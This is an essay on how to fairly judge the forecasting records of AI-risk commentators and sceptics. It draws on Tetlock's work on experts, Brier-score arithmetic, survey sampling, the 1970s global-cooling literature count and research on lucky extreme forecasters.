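The chance that someone in a group will have a perfect record depends heavily on the group's size. It is about 9% for 100 coin-tossers and over 99% for 5,000. If one camp has many more commentators than the other, it will probably include both the most impressive and the most embarrassing forecaster in the debate, even if the camps are equally skilled.

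In *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, Gardner applies this to an octopus that became famous for picking the winners of World Cup matches. The odds against calling eight coin tosses correctly are only about 256 to one, and millions of people were making predictions, so some were bound to finish with perfect records. Gardner suspects that a human pundit with Paul's record would have received book deals.

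Luck inflates the record of whichever AI commentator comes top, even though skill matters too. Suppose that the scores of 1,000 commentators follow a bell curve, and that skill accounts for about 65% of the spread, as in the Good Judgment Project. The best commentator would typically finish about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but the best guess for that person's next result would be about 2.1 above average. That is still excellent, but it describes only one person, picked from 1,000 for having the best record.

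### Why fame is a poor way to choose

Most critics pick someone well known rather than search for the best or worst record. Tetlock's early research on political experts suggests that this choice isn't more neutral, although it seems so. In a review of *Expert Political Judgment* for investors, LeCompte reports that overconfidence rose with prominence in the media. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as saying that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked far from the limelight.

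Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that "balanced" thinkers, who tend to argue in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The second correlation is modest. If both traits follow bell curves, an expert from the more balanced half has about a 59% chance of being in the less prominent half, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. So fame is a mild warning sign, and plenty of famous experts are careful. Tetlock thinks the causes run both ways, since journalists find confident experts more quotable and confident experts may seek more attention.

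Overconfidence can be expensive. In an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. On those forecasts, their average Brier score would be

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

They would have got the same score by answering 50% every time, and a score of 0.21 by answering 70%. A camp whose most confident members appear on television will therefore look worse than it is to anyone who grades only the broadcasts. The comparison is most distorted when a critic judges one camp by its television guests and the other by its researchers.

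Luu's two examples of AI sceptics fit this pattern. He prefers whitequark's reasoning to Zitron's, but whitequark has a much smaller audience. Luu quotes the programmer Michał Zalewski on why this happens. Zalewski says that positions that leave no room for doubt attract a following, the attention encourages people to go further, and eventually the opinion becomes part of a personal brand that they can't easily drop. He names Zitron as an example.

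Luu doesn't think this is inevitable. He guesses that Simon Willison, who writes about AI in a calm and practical style, has more readers among programmers than Zitron does. A programmer and a television producer might therefore name different people as the leading voice on AI, and so judge the quality of AI commentators differently.

### The case for holding the famous to account

A good argument for grading famous people anyway is that others act on what they say. A forecaster with 12 readers can be wrong for years without hurting anyone. If a movement's best-known members mislead the public or a government, they do real damage, even if some less prominent colleague knew better.

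Other members also benefit from a prominent member's audience. Luu found that people cite Zitron as someone who has looked at the numbers, so that their own claims seem to rest on numbers too. Anyone who has relied on his authority can't reasonably call him irrelevant when the numbers turn out to be wrong. Nor can a campaigner who quotes Yudkowsky's probabilities at a public meeting reasonably describe him as a marginal figure the following year.

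How much a prominent commentator should count depends on what the critic wants to know. Suppose a movement has 100 commentators, and nobody reads more than one of them. One has 900,000 readers and a poor Brier score of 0.40. The other 99 have 1,000 readers each and a decent average score of 0.20.

| What the critic measures | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Each commentator counts once | 0.20 |
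| Each reader counts once | 0.38 |

The 0.38 supports the criticism that the public has received bad forecasts from this camp, including complaints about newspapers that keep quoting the star and colleagues who promote him. If the criticism is that people in this camp are bad at forecasting, the relevant figure is the 0.20. Readers who switch from the star to one of the other 99 should expect much better forecasts, and a critic who uses the 0.38 against all 100 would discourage them from switching.

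### Choosing the list before the results

Pollsters begin with a sampling frame, a list of people or texts that they fix before looking at the answers, rather than picking people by hand. A critic can do the same for a movement, as long as the list is finished before anyone checks which forecasts came true. Surveys, signed statements and published work can all supply such a list.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. In a survey like this, an obscure economist's forecast counts as much as a famous one's. However, the groups are mostly defined by occupation rather than by allegiance to a movement.

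Surveys misrepresent a field when some groups in it are more willing to answer than others. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 computer scientists, half of whom are concerned about AI. If 30% of the concerned reply but only 10% of the rest do, the sample will contain 150 concerned people and 50 others, and three-quarters of the field will appear to be concerned. Estimates of each camp's accuracy can also be wrong, because the people who reply may know more about the subject than those who don't.

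A survey also has to take place before the outcome. Someone who wants to know what the concerned camp expected in 2015 can't rely on asking its members now. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' forecasts as less accurate.

Signed statements avoid the problem of memory, because they carry a date and a list of names. They are better evidence of who belonged to a movement than of what it forecast. Organisers who want many signatures will choose wording that many people can accept, which usually means leaving out dates and probabilities. Someone who signs a statement that AI could be very dangerous hasn't endorsed Pell's 70%. The list also leaves out people who agree with the statement but dislike petitions, and people the organisers didn't think to ask. A critic could still make good use of the list by looking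 up the forecasts that each signatory had made separately.

For older forecasts, the best source to draw on is usually what people published at the time. The clearest example is from climate science, where critics had argued from the field's track record for decades.

### Did scientists predict an ice age?

Some people argue that climate scientists forecast global cooling in the 1970s, so nobody should trust what they say about warming. The argument has some basis. Measurements in the 1960s showed that the world had been cooling since the 1940s, and some researchers thought that dust and other particles from human activity might cool it further. In 1975 *Newsweek* ran a much-quoted story called "The cooling world". Fleck and Connolley, a journalist and a climate modeller, complained on the website RealClimate that the two sides had been arguing with competing anecdotes.

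In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008), the climate scientist Thomas Peterson worked with Connolley and Fleck to count how many articles from 1965 to 1979 pointed to cooling, warming or neither. They searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and the library JSTOR for terms such as "global cooling" and "global warming", then followed up references in the articles they found and in histories of the subject. They kept articles that were relevant to the climate over the following decades or century. They classed articles as neutral if they predicted no change, discussed both warming and cooling influences without saying which would be stronger, or stated that too little was known to make a prediction.

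| | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7 | 20 | 44 |
| Share of papers | 10% | 28% | 62% |
| Citations up to 1983 | 325 | 424 | 2,043 |
| Citations per paper | 46 | 21 | 46 |

The numbers of papers match the full list that Peterson and colleagues printed. There was no consensus on cooling. Even if every neutral paper were counted as predicting cooling, warming papers would still outnumber cooling papers 44 to 27. The 24 eminent climatologists who answered a separate survey from 1977 also tended to expect slight warming.

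The citations are weaker evidence than they look. Peterson and colleagues point out that the cooling papers received only 12% of them, but there were few cooling papers to cite. Scientists cited the average cooling paper as often as the average warming paper (last row). Nearly half of the cooling citations (144 of 325) went to a 1971 article in which Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider said that a fourfold increase in airborne particles might trigger an ice age. Critics quickly found flaws in it, so some of those citations may well be objections.

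Up to the end of 1971, the list has three cooling papers, two neutral and five warming. One could reasonably argue that climate scientists were divided in 1971, though ten papers are weak evidence for any claim about a field. From 1972 onwards, the list has four cooling papers and 39 warming ones.

Peterson and colleagues sorted the papers about 30 years later, when they knew that the world had warmed. Connolley had also spent years rebutting the claim they were testing, so their sorting could have been biased. Readers can check this by sorting the listed papers themselves. Repeating the search would be harder, because following up references depends on judgement. The count also measures which way scientists leaned more than how well they forecast. Many of the papers made no dated forecast and only estimated the effect of carbon dioxide or dust. An estimate that dust cools the planet could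 be right even though the planet warmed, if carbon dioxide had the larger effect. By modern standards, only two of the papers got the direction of an effect wrong, one in the cooling group and one in the warming group.

Some scientists appear in more than one column. Schneider co-wrote the most-cited cooling paper in 1971, and by 1975 his name was on three of the warming papers. A critic who quotes the 1971 article as the view of climate science is unfair to both the field and Schneider.

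Quotation can also go wrong in smaller ways. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period should be ending, "leading into the next glacial age". He cut the sentence just before the words "some 20,000 years from now". The report's next sentence said human interference had possibly, or even probably, already put the climate on a different path. The *Newsweek* story quoted four scientists by name, none of whom offered a forecast.

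A similar count for AI would be worth doing but harder. Much of the forecasting by both camps appears in forum posts, newsletters and podcasts, which no single archive covers. One prolific blogger could dominate the count for a category. People who consider the subject overblown may never write about it, so a count of texts will tend to miss the least interested sceptics. Counting each author once per year would help, as would having one person from each camp independently sort every text.

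### Fringe voices

Even with a good list, members of a movement will say that some of the people on it don't belong. A fringe voice is someone who shares a movement's label but whose specific forecast few others in it accepted at the time. Movements do contain such people, and other members can reasonably decline to answer for them. But members also have a motive to call someone a fringe voice once his forecast has failed.

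A movement that expels every forecaster whose forecast fails will have a perfect record, because it changes the definition of a member after each failure. Philosophers call this the "no true Scotsman" move. The name comes from an example in which a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he meets a Scotsman who does, he replies that no *true* Scotsman does.

Letting any member stand for the movement is no better. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of having made an absurd forecast. The probability that a movement of 500 people contains at least one such forecast is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. If each member's chance were 10%, the probability would be practically 100%. Finding an absurd forecast therefore gives almost no help in telling the two movements apart.

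Whether a forecast represents a movement should be judged only on evidence from before the outcome. Useful evidence includes whether other members endorsed the forecast, relied on it or publicly disagreed with it. The argument over global cooling shows how each kind can mislead.

An endorsement should count only if it is of the forecast itself, because people often praise or repost someone whose numbers they don't accept. Even someone who writes a book's preface may not agree with the book. Lowell Ponte's *The Cooling* (1976) warned that cooling could lead to billions of deaths by 2050. Reid Bryson, one of the few prominent climatologists who expected cooling, wrote the preface, but he said there were "very few pages" he could accept as a scientist without questioning their accuracy, precision or balance.

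Acting on a forecast is harder to fake than saying you believe it. People who change careers, spend money or campaign for a law because of a forecast have shown that they take it seriously, though not that they think it probable.

Public dissent, if it comes early enough, is a movement's best defence against being held responsible for one member's forecast. In 1968 Bryson told a symposium in Dallas that atmospheric pollution could explain the recent fall in temperatures. J. Murray Mitchell, who had identified the fall, was on the same panel and said that by his calculations there were too few particles to account for it. He allowed that particles might eventually cool the planet more than carbon dioxide warmed it. When Bryson and a colleague published a paper on cooling in 1976, another researcher challenged it within a year.

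Silence is much harder to interpret. Refuting a forecast takes time, and Luu estimates that he would need 30 to 60 minutes to answer 90 seconds of one Zitron talk, even with all the facts at hand. Members may also keep quiet because, as Alexander says, criticising an ally gives the other side ammunition. So a movement should get a lot of credit for early dissent and only a little blame for its absence.

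By these criteria, Bryson's expectation of cooling should be attributed to him and a few colleagues. Few papers supported it, and others openly disputed it. In 1979, a US National Research Council panel reviewed the state of the science and warned about greenhouse warming in its report, without mentioning cooling.

### One failed forecast from each camp

People relied on Yudkowsky's early forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. It shaped the original plan of the institute that became MIRI, so those who donated to that plan or worked on it were acting partly on the forecast. It is harder to show that they endorsed the forecast, because some may have thought nanotechnology unlikely but too dangerous to ignore. Garfinkel criticised the forecast 12 years after its deadline, so that criticism doesn't count as dissent at the time.

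That is enough to count the miss against Yudkowsky and, to a lesser degree, against the institute's early supporters, but not against the concerned camp of 2026. Someone who joined the movement in 2020 after reading Cotra's report neither endorsed the nanotechnology forecast nor relied on it. If they now defer to Yudkowsky, the miss is a reason to defer less, but it shouldn't be counted as theirs.

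For the sceptics, the obvious case is Zitron's 2024 claim that AI performance had reached its ceiling, which many of his readers endorsed. After Luu published his review, people told him he was wrong because models had not improved since 2023 or 2024. It is less clear whether anyone relied on the claim, because Luu's evidence is about what people said online and doesn't include an investor or official who made a decision because of it.

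Some commenters dissented early on. Luu found that discussions of Zitron's articles had usually included comments pointing out his errors. It is hard to tell how many of these commenters were sceptics themselves. An absence of dissent on Zitron's own Reddit forum would mean very little, because other Reddit users say its moderators ban people who post evidence of progress.

This failed forecast therefore counts against Zitron and the readers who repeated it, who seem to be a sizeable part of popular scepticism. It doesn't count against sceptics such as Narayanan, Kapoor and Bender, who never claimed there was a ceiling.

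In both cases, more than one person shares the blame, but far fewer than the whole camp. The evidence of who shares it is patchy because nobody recorded at the time who agreed with what. Members who don't want to answer for an ally's forecast can help by saying so before the deadline, ideally with a probability of their own.

### When the fringe turns out to be right

Under these criteria, a correct prediction that only a few people accept doesn't count in favour of the wider group either. In 1930 the Serbian engineer Milutin Milankovitch calculated that regular changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit would cause ice ages to come and go, but he convinced few people. By the late 1970s better dating of past ice ages had convinced most scientists, but his prediction still doesn't count in favour of 1930s geologists as a group.

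Concern about AI has a similar history, and was still marginal when Matthews dismissed it in 2015. The small movement that gave the warnings can now take credit for them, but computer science as a field can't, because most of its members weren't giving them. This history is also a reason not to use "fringe" as an insult. If few people accept a forecast, that is a reason not to hold others responsible for it, but the forecast could still be right.

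Equally, someone who was right early is not necessarily a good forecaster. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied people who correctly predict rare events. They used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. In each case, a successful extreme prediction could be a sign of poor judgement.

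Careful forecasters rarely make extreme predictions, because extreme events are rare. As Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to what they see make many more such predictions, so they also get more of them right. Suppose ten market shocks occur in 200 quarters. A careful forecaster predicts four shocks and is right twice, while a reckless one predicts 50 and is right five times. The reckless forecaster has more than twice as many correct predictions to publicise, but also 45 false alarms.

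The newspaper survey covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who correctly called the most extreme events (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The most accurate forecaster in the final period was Sung Won Sohn, who had expected high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

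Denrell also defends people who sensibly predicted against a surprise. He thinks those who doubted that Elvis or the Beatles would succeed were probably reading the available evidence correctly, although they look foolish now. The same defence may apply to some people who dismissed AI risk in 2015, though Matthews doesn't claim it for himself.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the concerned camp. Denrell and Fang studied economists who made the same kind of forecast every quarter, in a field where luck plays a large part. A movement that said for 20 years that AI would matter was making a single long-term forecast, so its success can't be compared with a rate of false alarms in the same way. But the finding suggests that better evidence may lie in unremarkable, forgotten forecasts, such as those of benchmark scores in the 2025 survey.

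The sceptics may face the same problem soon. Suppose a commentator says every January that there is a 70% chance of a crash in AI shares that year, and the crash comes in the sixth year. Newspapers will credit her with predicting it, but her average Brier score over the six years would be 0.42, worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% each time. Nobody would remember the forecasts of a colleague who said 20% every year, but he would have scored 0.14.
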